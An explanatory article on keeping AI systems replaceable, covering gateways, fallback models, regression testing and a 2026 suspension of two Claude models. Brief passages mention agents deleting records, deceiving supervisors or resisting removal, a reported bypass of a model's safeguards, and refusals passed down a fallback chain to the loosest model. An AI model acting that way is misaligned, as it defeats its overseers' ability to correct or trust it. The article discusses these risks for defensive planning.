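# Backup models, common interfaces and replacement drills as safeguards against dependence on one AI system

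## What is dependence on one AI system, and how suddenly can a model be lost?

An organisation depends on one AI system when losing that system would stop the organisation's work or make it much slower, worse or more expensive. The problem has grown as companies moved from asking chatbots questions to giving AI agents whole tasks, such as fixing software, sorting customer requests or migrating a database. Some of these tasks now run for hours unsupervised. Engineers try to keep any one model replaceable by using a common interface to several models, tests that compare an old model with a new one, a backup model kept ready, and drills in which a team removes the usual model to see whether the work continues.

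### The parts of an agent

A model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, is the trained network that produces an agent's outputs. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. Customers' programs usually reach the model through an API, an interface that takes a request and returns the model's answer.

An agent consists of a model, a harness and the state they work from. A model alone cannot open a file or send an email, so it needs a harness, which is the software that passes prompts to the model, runs the tool calls it returns and stores the results. State is everything else the work depends on, including the agent's memory, session history, files and unfinished tasks.

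When a provider withdraws a model, the harness usually still runs and most of the state is still on disk, but the network that wrote the notes and could interpret them is gone. The incoming model (the successor) has to pick up from the outgoing one (the incumbent), and the transfer of a task or a history between them is called a handoff.

A gateway is software that offers one common interface to models from several providers, and a router decides which model receives each request. A fallback model takes over when the usual one is unavailable. A warm standby is a fallback model whose access, capacity, prompts and tests are kept current so that it can take over quickly. A regression suite is a fixed set of tests for checking whether behaviour got worse after a change. In a replacement drill, an organisation withdraws its usual model on purpose and has another do the work.

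### General and particular dependence

"Dependence on AI" can mean two things, which need different remedies. Dependence is general when people cannot do the work without some AI model. It is particular when the work needs one specific system and a comparable one cannot replace it.

The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) describes both kinds of dependence in a commentary on an outage of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Its hypothetical example of general dependence is a group of developers whose output halves when their coding assistant fails, which it treats as a possible sign of poor documentation and onboarding. A second assistant from another company would hide those weaknesses without fixing them. Its example of particular dependence is an application with a single provider's address written into its code. That application will fail whenever the provider does, even if its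 developers can work perfectly well without AI.

Dependence on a particular model is harder to fix when it comes from the model's ability than when it comes from a wrong address. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the coding-agent company Cognition, Cognition's Alberti says that agents on earlier models stayed on task for a few minutes, maybe an hour, before they lost track of it. With Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, Cognition leaves them to work through the night. Alberti also recalls a database migration that an earlier Opus model technically finished but with subtle bugs. The story is marketing, and Anthropic picked the customer. If the account is right, though, a company that relies on Fable 5 for overnight work could switch to an older model in seconds and discover only days later that the older model does the work less well.

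The safeguards address only dependence on a particular model, not dependence on AI in general. A firm where no employee understands the billing system any more gains little from having a second model. For general dependence, Thoughtworks recommends that people review code and understand systems without relying on a model for explanations, and that products keep working in a simpler form when their AI features fail, for instance by switching from AI search to plain keyword search.

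### Measuring replaceability

Replaceability is a matter of degree, and it takes three quantities to describe it.

- **Time to switch** runs from the start of the changeover until the successor does the work to a standard the organisation accepts.
- **Quality lost** is the gap between the two models on the same tasks. If the incumbent completes 90 test tasks out of 100 and the successor 81, the loss is nine points, although an average like this can hide a collapse on one kind of task.
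- **Money spent** includes the cost of staying ready, which the organisation pays even if it never loses a model, and the cost of the switch itself.

These three figures trade off against one another. A team can switch within a minute if it accepts whatever quality the fallback gives, or keep nearly all the quality by spending a month on prompts and tests. A claim that a model is replaceable therefore means little without all three figures.

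The harm from a slow switch depends on how much warning the team gets. If switching takes *T* and the warning is *W*, work stops for *T − W*, or not at all if *W* is longer. A team that needs three days to change models will hardly notice a retirement announced two months ahead, but with an hour's warning it will be idle for almost three days. This assumes that someone reads the warning when it arrives and can start switching at once, and any delay can lengthen the stoppage.

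### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a single evening. The company had released both on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the events that led to the loss began when Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

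According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's export control order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

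Anthropic's status notice, preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), went up at 8:50 pm Eastern, when Fable 5 still worked for at least some people. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, by the software developer Willison (2026), includes the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm, and at 9:59 pm the API returned an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8. Anthropic had four hours and 38 minutes between the order and the cutoff, but customers who saw the status notice immediately had only 69 minutes. The cutoff came on a Friday night in the eastern US, when it was about four in the morning in Berlin.

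What happened next depended on the harness. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces reported that new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while API calls to Fable 5 returned errors. An agent in the middle of a task would have received that error at its next call, and its session would have ended there unless its harness had instructions for handling the error. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, rerouted a user's request to another model. Paul_Harker, in *[Bug] I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead* complained on its forum that he had selected Fable 5 and was getting Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model. The reply was that Fable 5 was unavailable, so his request had gone to an available model. The rerouting kept him working, but he took it for a fault, and a less attentive user might have judged the output without knowing which model had produced it.

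Buying the same model through a second company did not help, because the model itself was withdrawn. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from Amazon's cloud service AWS, which resold both models, telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. A second host is still sensible protection against a failure of the provider's own servers, and Thoughtworks mentions it as a way to get redundancy without switching to a model that gives different outputs.

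Switching to another Claude model did help, because the order didn't cover the others. Willison was back at work on 13 June, using Opus 4.8 to investigate a programming problem, and it found several promising solutions. Switching took almost no time for one developer with a new task. A company has more to check, and those checks take just as long even if the technical change takes only a minute. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to review internal policies, customer commitments, data-handling restrictions, validation procedures and sector rules before rerouting any work.

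A log kept by IsDown (2026) shows elevated errors on the fallback, Opus 4.8, from 10:03 pm Eastern, four minutes after Willison's cutoff. The log gives no cause, and the model had also had errors earlier that week, so a rush of displaced users may not have been the cause. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) covers another incident, on the morning of 17 June, which took more than an hour and a half to resolve. A second Anthropic report with the same title covers one that afternoon.

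The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, with access through cloud resellers to follow. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so customers who had waited for Fable 5 still had some of their requests handled by the fallback model.

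The episode was a mild test of dependence because Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days, too short a time for most customers to build much around it or for their agents to accumulate much state. The episode is good evidence of how quickly a model can disappear, but we can learn little from it about the effects of losing a model after a year of work.

It was also mild because the provider survived. A fallback from the same company was enough only because the order named two models. That fallback would have been useless if Anthropic itself had become unavailable. Shorter failures across a provider's models do occur. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes nearly three hours on 24 August when requests to Fable 5, Opus 5 and other Claude models all failed at elevated rates.

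### Warning times in other kinds of loss

An outage gives no warning. Thoughtworks wrote about one that began early on 2 June 2026, ten days before the suspension, and affected the Claude API, the Claude Code programming tool and models as far back as Opus 4.6. Unlike with every other kind of loss, the model normally comes back by itself, probably before a slow team has finished switching. The team therefore has to decide whether to switch at all, and if the work can wait until the afternoon, it may be right to do nothing.

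Commercial cutoffs tend to come with a date, though the date may change. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it announced on 30 June that subscribers would have the model within their plans through 7 July and would then have to buy usage credits. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported that the company had moved the deadline to 12 July after a backlash online. Anthropic then revised the terms again. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, the more expensive subscriptions kept the model from 20 July with reduced limits, while Pro and Team Standard subscribers got a single $100 credit and then paid API prices. These changes extended the notice from about a week to nearly three. Subscribers could keep Fable 5 by paying more, so the first effect of such a cutoff is a higher cost, and quality falls only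 for those who will not or cannot pay.

Scheduled retirement is the gentlest way to lose a model, because providers set the date in advance. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were retired on 15 June 2026, and Claude Marketplaces reminded its readers that calls to them would now fail. Sonnet 4's full identifier carries the date 14 May 2025, thirteen months earlier, which fits a cycle of roughly one forced migration a year. But advance notice protects a team only if its chosen replacement stays available. A team that had planned to move from Opus 4 to Fable 5 that week would have found both gone by Monday.

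Governments can also act on the buyer's side. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Because the label applies to the company, a buyer that responds by dropping Anthropic loses every Claude model at once and cannot use Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5.

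Finally, an organisation may remove a model itself because an agent has misbehaved, for example by deleting records or deceiving its supervisors. The organisation can then decide how much warning time to allow, but the cautious choice is to allow none, because an untrusted model would keep working while the successor was prepared. An agent that resisted removal would make this harder. The Fable 5 order was a similar case. The government acted on a reported weakness in the model's safeguards, and Anthropic's objection that the weakness was minor did not give its customers any more time.

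| Kind of loss | Case | Warning to customers | Least fallback that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Claude, 2 June 2026 | None | Another provider's model, if several fail together |
| Government order to the provider | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | 69 minutes at most | Another model from the same provider |
| Commercial cutoff | Fable 5 on cheaper plans, July 2026 | About one week, later almost three | Another model, or a larger budget |
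| Scheduled retirement | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, 15 June 2026 | A date set in advance | A newer model from the same provider |
| Buyer drops the provider | "Supply-chain risk" label, 2026 | Depends on the buyer's order | Another provider's model |

A company that needs a week to change models could have handled the July cutoff, but not the outage or the order, which required a backup that was already working. Security practitioners drew a similar lesson from June. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, security chief at the password-manager company Dashlane, advises building systems so that models can be switched out. The article also suggests, after a conversation with Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, that a company reliant on one model might mix frontier models with older and open-weight ones. Open-weight models are those whose trained network anyone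 can download. No provider can switch off a copy that a company runs itself, although a government could still forbid its use.

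## How do common interfaces and routers make models interchangeable?

A program written for one provider's API usually needs changes before it can call another provider's model, because providers name settings and format conversations and tool calls differently. A gateway translates between these APIs, so an organisation can write its program once, in the gateway's format, and change models by editing a line of configuration. This works well for simple requests but less well for agents, which use more of the features that differ between models.

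### One request through a gateway

Suppose an agent has to answer a customer who wants a refund. Its harness sends the gateway a request in the common format, usually a copy of OpenAI's chat format. The request names a model and lists the messages so far, the tools the model may use, and settings such as the maximum length of the answer.

An adapter then rewrites the request for the provider that runs the model. OpenAI's format keeps the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) in the list of messages, while Anthropic's API takes it in a separate field. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes an adapter that takes the system prompt out of the list and relabels the other messages for Anthropic's format. When the answer arrives, the gateway translates it back.

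If the call fails for a reason that may soon pass, such as a momentary server error, the gateway tries again, but simultaneous retries can cause further failures. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 100 agents that all met such an error at once and retried at the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries exceeded the provider's rate limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently although the original fault had been brief. The remedy is to lengthen the wait after each failure and add a random amount to it, so that the agents spread out. Pandey and Singh both work for Metriqual, which runs its own gateway, but engineers knew this problem and its remedy long before language models.

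The gateway must also detect when a model is failing and stop calling it. It can send the model small test requests, called health checks, or count how many real requests fail. When failures pass a limit, a circuit breaker temporarily blocks further calls to that model. In an example from LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, part of the manual for a popular open-source gateway, a copy of a model that fails more than three calls within 30 seconds gets no traffic for the next 30 seconds.

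The gateway then moves to the next model on an ordered list of fallbacks. LiteLLM allows separate lists for requests that are too long, requests that break a provider's content rules, and all other errors, since a model that solves one of these problems may not solve another. In outline, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
for model in [first_choice, fallback_1, fallback_2]:
    if breaker_open(model) or too_long(request, model):
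        continue                          # try the next model
    for attempt in 0 .. max_retries:
        if time_is_up(): return error
        reply = send(translate(request, model))
        if usable(reply):
            return translate_back(reply), model
        count_failure(model)              # may open the breaker
        if not temporary(reply): break    # try the next model
        wait(growing delay + random amount)
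return error
```

The time limit is easy to get wrong. LiteLLM's example allows ten seconds for a call and three retries, so the gateway could spend 40 seconds on the first model before it tries the second. If the customer's application times out after 30 seconds, the request fails before the gateway reaches the fallback. LiteLLM also offers a simpler fallback function that goes through the list of models once, with no time limit or circuit breaker. A team that wants those features needs LiteLLM's *Router*, which can keep its record of failing models in a shared database.

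Failures partway through an answer are harder to hide. Many products show the text as the model produces it, so the user may already have read two paragraphs when the connection drops. LiteLLM warns developers not to assume that a fallback can restart such an answer without the user noticing.

The fallback model also needs the conversation. In the common format, every request carries the visible history, so the gateway only has to forward the same request. *ContinuityBench* reports that its own gateway preserved context in 99.2% of 750 failovers, against almost none for a "standard" gateway. The comparison is unfair because the "standard" gateway forwarded only the user's last message, while the paper itself describes LiteLLM and another gateway, Portkey, as forwarding the request unchanged. The 99.2% figure does show that a fallback model can nearly always recall a fact from earlier in a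 conversation if it receives the full text. Forwarding doesn't help with history that a provider keeps on its own servers.

This works only if someone has written the fallback list. When Fable 5 disappeared in June 2026, the coding platform GitLab already had a gateway. But according to GitLab's incident record, *2026-06-13* (2026), people who had selected Fable 5 in its agent chat received errors and had to choose another model by hand. GitLab fixed the problem by removing Fable 5 from the service. A notice from another company, LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, reports that requests naming Fable 5 returned an error, while automatic routing skipped the model.

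A team should be able to find out when a fallback model has taken over. LiteLLM's spending log records which model a program requested, which model produced the response and how many fallbacks the gateway attempted, so the team can later find and recheck the fallback's responses.

### Routers that save money

Much of the research on routers aims instead to send easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only if a trained scorer rates the answer as inadequate. RouteLLM (Ong and colleagues, 2024) is trained on human preferences between answers and picks a weak or strong model before either one answers. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), FrugalGPT matched GPT-4's accuracy on one dataset at a fifth of the cost. RouteLLM kept about 95%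 of GPT-4's score on a conversation benchmark while cutting costs by a factor of about 3.7, with smaller savings on mathematics and general knowledge.

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, put more than 16 routers into one software library and express their shared goal in a single formula. The router should maximise the average of

*quality − λ × cost*

over all requests, where λ sets how much quality the operator will give up to save money. The formula has no term for whether a model is available. Suppose model A has an expected quality of 0.9 and a cost of 0.2, model B has 0.7 and 0.1, and λ is 1. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.6, so the router picks A. If A goes offline, its score is still 0.7 and the router keeps picking it. An engineer could multiply quality by the chance that the model answers, or take A off the list before the router chooses, as a circuit breaker does. Either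 way, somebody has to add it.

A money-saving router can create a new dependence. If the strong model in a cascade like FrugalGPT's disappears, only the cheap model's rejected answers remain for hard requests. The cheapest adequate pair of models may also come from one provider, which is a poor choice for continuity. Newer designs such as *R2-Router* (2026), which also adjusts the length limit on each model's answer, still select models by quality and cost.

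The savings are less certain than the early results suggested. Feng and colleagues found that learned routers did 14.6% better than the best single model. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested routers on a pool of 13 leading models and compared them with GPT-5, the most accurate model in the pool. The best router cut costs by 31.7% without losing accuracy, but several could not match GPT-5, and some, including FrugalGPT, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The studies may disagree partly because the largest model did only moderately well in Feng and colleagues' tests, which left routers more room to improve on it.

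### Where the common interface leaks

Engineers use the term "leaks" for differences between models that the common format doesn't hide. A leak may cause an error, which someone will notice, or it may change the answer while the gateway reports success. Many of the documented examples come from switching from one Anthropic model to another. Switching to another company's model will probably cause more leaks.

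**Tool calls.** A harness sometimes has to make the model call a tool when it might otherwise reply in words. OpenAI's format has a setting called "required" that does this, and LiteLLM translates it to Anthropic's equivalent, "any". Fable 5 accepted that setting, but its successor, Fable 5.1, returns an error. The same request fails after an upgrade even though LiteLLM translated it correctly. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the model always reasons first and that a forced call would skip this step. It advises developers to state in the prompt when the model should use the tool.

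Adapters can have bugs too. Models often deliver answers in small pieces, and each piece carries a number showing which tool call it belongs to. Pandey and Singh trace a bug in LiteLLM, since fixed, that gave every piece the number zero. The receiving program so joined the inputs of two calls into one invalid string and saved it in the conversation history. The error appeared only on the next turn, and it looked like a network fault.

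Programs often need structured output, meaning an answer in a fixed data format such as JSON. Forcing a tool call was one way to get it, and Anthropic now offers a strict mode for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, organisations that manage their own encryption keys can use strict mode with Opus 5.5 but not with Fable 5.2. If they switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, their own software has to check the format.

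A conversation that fits the first model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, may be too long for the fallback's. The published limits are counted in tokens and aren't directly comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic says the same text takes roughly 30% more tokens on models since Opus 4.7 than on older Claude models. A history of 160,000 tokens by the old count would be about 208,000 by the new one, too long for a 200,000-token window. LiteLLM can check the length before it sends a request, but the operator has to turn this check on.

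**Prompt caching and reasoning.** Providers can store a processed copy of the start of a conversation so the model need not process it again on every turn. A fallback model has no such copy and must process the whole history on its first turn, which takes longer and costs more. The switch may also lose the first model's reasoning. Anthropic returns this reasoning in blocks that the harness sends back on later turns. Fable 5.1 can read earlier models' blocks, but earlier models cannot read its blocks, so a failover from Fable 5.1 to an earlier model drops them. The request still succeeds, and Anthropic reports the loss only if the harness has asked for such reports. LiteLLM removes any reasoning that a fallback model at another provider cannot decrypt, because the request would otherwise fail.

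When Fable 5's safety classifiers decline a request, the API returns the ordinary success code and gives "refusal" as the stop reason (Aesop Academy, 2026). A gateway that checks only for error codes will pass the refusal on as if it were an answer. The web-hosting company Vercel also lets customers fall back to another model after a refusal. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) shows them how to list Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 as substitutes, because Fable 5's new classifiers might decline routine coding. Anthropic has a similar feature for Fable 5.2, but it allows only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as substitutes, so it doesn't help if Anthropic is unavailable. Organisations should think carefully before they turn every refusal into a fallback, because a long enough list will pass a refused request along until it reaches whichever model has the loosest rules.

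Teams tune their prompts to one model, and the next model may respond differently. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Fable 5.1 from reasoning first, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Reasoning counts towards the limit on answer length, so a request with a low limit can now end before the model writes any text for the user. The default effort level also differs between models. It is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. If a program never set the effort level, its costs, delays and results will change after a switch between the two, without producing an error.

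### Shared features or provider-specific code

Teams can respond to these leaks by using only the features that every model on the list supports. Plain messages, optional tool calls and a length limit will work almost anywhere, and a team that stays within them can switch quickly. But it gives up caching controls, strict output formats and fine control over reasoning, which can determine whether a long task is affordable or reliable. The set of shared features can also change. A team that treated forced tool calls as a shared feature would have had to rewrite its requests for Fable 5.1.

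A team can instead write separate code for each provider. This lets it make full use of its main model, but it must also maintain a second version that seldom runs. Errors in that version can go unnoticed for months, until an outage forces the team to use it.

A compromise is to keep one internal format but give each fallback its own settings. In LiteLLM, an entry in the fallback list can be a model's name or a set of settings, such as a different key or address, that the software merges into the call. The main model could then use strict output while ordinary code checks the fallback's answers. This is probably the best arrangement for most agents, as long as the team tests every entry, because it preserves the main model's special features and keeps the differences in a few places where an engineer can see them.

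### What the Model Context Protocol makes portable

The common chat format is a convention that grew out of one company's API. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is an open standard for connecting a harness to outside tools. A program called an MCP server lists its tools, with a description and an input format for each, and any harness that supports the protocol can call them. A company that has connected its ticketing system this way can keep the connection when it changes models. Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*, a secondary account, reports that tool calls over MCP kept working for the remaining Claude models after Fable 5 was suspended.

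MCP makes tools portable, but it does not standardise how models use them. Two models given the same list of tools may choose different ones or fill in the same field differently. The protocol also does not transfer a prompt tuned to one model or the reasoning behind a half-finished task.

Some MCP servers change their list of tools during a conversation, and even this can cause errors. Anthropic's migration guide warns that Fable 5.2 counts such a change as an edit to the conversation. If the harness then sends back reasoning from before the change, the API returns an error by default. The same change does not invalidate reasoning from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. If a team upgrades from either of those models to Fable 5.2, its requests could therefore start to fail even though its MCP servers are the same.

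### The gateway as a point of failure

When every request passes through a gateway, a gateway outage cuts off every model behind it. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies run language models, calls the gateway the single point of entry and says that it needs health checks, circuit breakers and retries to stay available. These mechanisms can also fail. *FailureAtlas* describes a LiteLLM bug in a counter that limited how many requests could run at once on a key. When a provider's error interrupted a request, the counter did not go back down. After enough errors it reached its limit, and the gateway rejected every new request on that key, although none was running. Because provider errors triggered the bug, it was most likely to occur when a team needed its fallback. In another case, a health check ran a slow database query and held up every other request while it waited.

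A security failure can do more damage. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the compromise. The added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where programs often keep their API keys, and sent what it found to the attackers. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) notes that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to set off the theft, even if no program used it. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, names the same two versions in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

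Accounts differ on how long the compromised packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives 13:38 as the time of the quarantine, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00, so relying on the shorter figure would be unwise. The attack did not reach customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run bundle of the gateway and everything it needs), because that image uses fixed versions of its components.

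For an organisation with several providers, the theft is worse than an ordinary outage. A gateway needs keys for all the models it can call, so one theft can expose the keys for the main model and every fallback. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on the machine. Until they did, a backup provider's key on the same gateway was no safer than the main provider's.

Vercel lost access to Fable 5 in June. It announced that it had suspended the model for all users of its gateway and did not know whether access would return, but that Anthropic's other models still worked. Netlify's *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) carries a similar notice, and LLM Gateway lost the model on both its direct route to Anthropic and its route through Amazon. The gateways themselves still worked and gave customers a quick way to switch to another model.

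To guard against losing the gateway, a team can run more than one copy of it, install a fixed version and delay updates. These steps are not enough if every copy has the same fault. A stronger precaution is to connect to at least one provider without the gateway, using a key stored elsewhere. This connection needs its own small adapter, which brings back some of the work the gateway was meant to remove. The team also has to test the connection along with the ordinary fallbacks. LiteLLM's gateway has ignored requests for a simulated failure since version 1.85.0, so according to its manual, operators should provoke a real provider error on a test system.

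## How can you tell whether a replacement model behaves well enough?

A gateway can get an answer from a second model within seconds, but that answer may be wrong, badly formatted or much more expensive. Teams use a regression suite to compare the replacement with the current model, which is a useful baseline because the organisation has already accepted its work, including its mistakes.

### Building a regression suite

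The test cases should come from the organisation's own work, because public benchmarks measure general ability. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*, a Thoughtworks testing guide, that the top model on a coding benchmark may still break a financial company's formatting rules. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set of cases covering the main workflows and the failures a team has already seen. The team freezes this set and reruns it whenever it changes the model or the prompt, or substantially updates the documents the model uses to answer.

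For an agent that handles refunds, a test case would hold a customer's message, the order records the agent would look up, and a description of an acceptable result. Storing the records with the case ensures that both models get the same order data. Ordinary code can check whether the reply has the right format and whether the agent called the refund tool with the right order number and amount. A person or an automatic grader, usually another language model with a marking prompt, has to judge the explanation to the customer. Two good replies may be worded very differently, so they should be compared on facts and rules.

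The successor may also refuse an ordinary refund or approve one it should turn down, so the test suite needs cases of both kinds and should count the two errors separately. It should measure time and cost over whole tasks, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it reasons at length or makes extra tool calls.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate pass mark for each kind of risk. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce valid formatting every time and commit no security violations. A replacement that writes better database code but insecure login pages would fail, however high its overall score.

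### How an average hides lost answers

Suppose a suite has 100 cases. The incumbent gets 80 right and the successor gets 85.

| | Successor right | Successor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Incumbent wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The successor scores five points higher than the incumbent but fails eight cases that the incumbent got right. Researchers call these negative flips, and the negative flip rate here is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If all eight cases involve orders paid with two cards, the company can no longer handle those orders, despite the higher average score.

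Real updates can be worse than this. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open-weight models. Mistral 7B's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 12.7 points between versions 0.2 and 0.3, but the new version failed 132 of the 559 problems that the old one had solved, a flip rate of 23.6%. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 had a flip rate of only 2.6% on the same problem set.

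Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip, using the models' confidence and several measures of how far the update had changed their outputs. No measure worked best for every task and update, so a team still has to run its cases and read the ones that flipped.

Some flips happen by chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A team can estimate how many by running the incumbent twice on the same questions and comparing the answers. It has to do this, and save the answers, before the provider shuts the incumbent down.

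### Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku

Many developers replace a retired model only after it has been shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired models, and estimates that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mention an evaluation or a regression suite. Human annotators classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to software in use, so not all of them were emergencies. Projects that already had a gateway or similar layer were about as late as the others.

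*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the customer-service software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku more carefully. The model was part of a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. The system receives a question and a set of documents, and returns an answer with citations or a flag that it cannot answer. Verint's products go through such a migration about once a year. Kim lists only 60 days' notice from Anthropic for Claude 3 Haiku, with shutdown on 20 April 2026.

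Verint's selection had six steps:

1. Choose candidates that have passed internal vetting and meet the cost limits.
2. Drop models that struggle to produce the required output format.
3. Count each model's "I don't know" answers and compare its correctness with the incumbent's.
4. Drop models with a significantly higher "I don't know" rate or response time, or a measurable fall in correctness.
5. Check the style of the remaining models' answers, adjust the prompt if necessary and test again.
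6. Pick a set of models that covers every region and type of input, using price and quality to decide between them.

Verint counts "I don't know" separately because it prefers an admission of ignorance to a confident mistake. Many automatic graders treat the two as equally bad. Verint took its test questions from two public sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD, and from a smaller internal set about customer-service documents. Three assessors marked 146 answers by hand to check how reliable the automatic graders were. Verint then discarded SQuAD because its sample contained too few wrong answers to measure how often a grader would accept one.

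### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Verint's best grader was Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to check answers against the source documents. On the internal questions, the assessors judged 40 answers right and 14 wrong. The grader accepted 37 of the right answers, but also 5 of the wrong ones.

Casey and colleagues add one to each count, a standard way to avoid overconfidence with small samples. This gives a true positive rate (the share of right answers that the grader accepts) of 38/42, or 90.5%. The false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts) is 6/16, or 37.5%. The chance that an answer is right then depends on the grader's verdict:

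*right, if accepted = 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) = 0.71*

*right, if rejected = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.625) = 0.13*

The grader accepted 73.5% of the answers from Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon model. The corrected estimate is therefore

*0.735 × 0.71 + 0.265 × 0.13 = 0.56*

or 56%, which agrees with the published figure of 55.9%.

The two rates are uncertain. The false positive rate is estimated from only 14 wrong answers, so its 90% interval runs from 19% to 58%. The Bayesian method treats each rate as a range of plausible values and repeats the calculation many times with different values from that range. It also allows for the limited number of test questions. The spread of the results gives an interval for the difference between two models.

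The correction has a flaw, however. It assumes that, before the grader gives its verdict, every answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The assessors accepted 74% of the internal answers they marked, so this assumption is too pessimistic, and it pulls all the estimates towards 50%. A more common correction, set out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), does without it:

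*true share right = (share accepted − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)*

For Nova 2 Lite, the common formula gives (0.735 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375), or 68%. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model whose answers the grader accepted 81.9% of the time, it gives 84%, while Verint's method gives 61%. Both methods rank the models in the same order, which is what Verint needed. But the gap between these two models is about 16 percentage points by the common formula and only five by Verint's, so a company that wants to know how many wrong answers its customers will get should not use Verint's method.

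The common formula breaks down when the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. In Verint's data, a correctness grader from RAGAS, a popular testing toolkit, accepted 76.2% of right answers to the internal questions and 68.8% of wrong ones, so its verdicts were weak evidence of whether an answer was right. It accepted 78.3% of Qwen3-32B's answers, which the formula converts to an impossible accuracy of 128%. Verint's method gives 51%, which is possible but comes almost entirely from the method's starting assumption.

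Both corrections assume that the grader makes the same mistakes on every model's answers. Casey and colleagues think this is reasonable because their grader could see reference answers. But the grader was a Claude model and might have been lenient with other Claude models. Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked first, but Verint did not choose it, so any leniency probably did not affect the decision.

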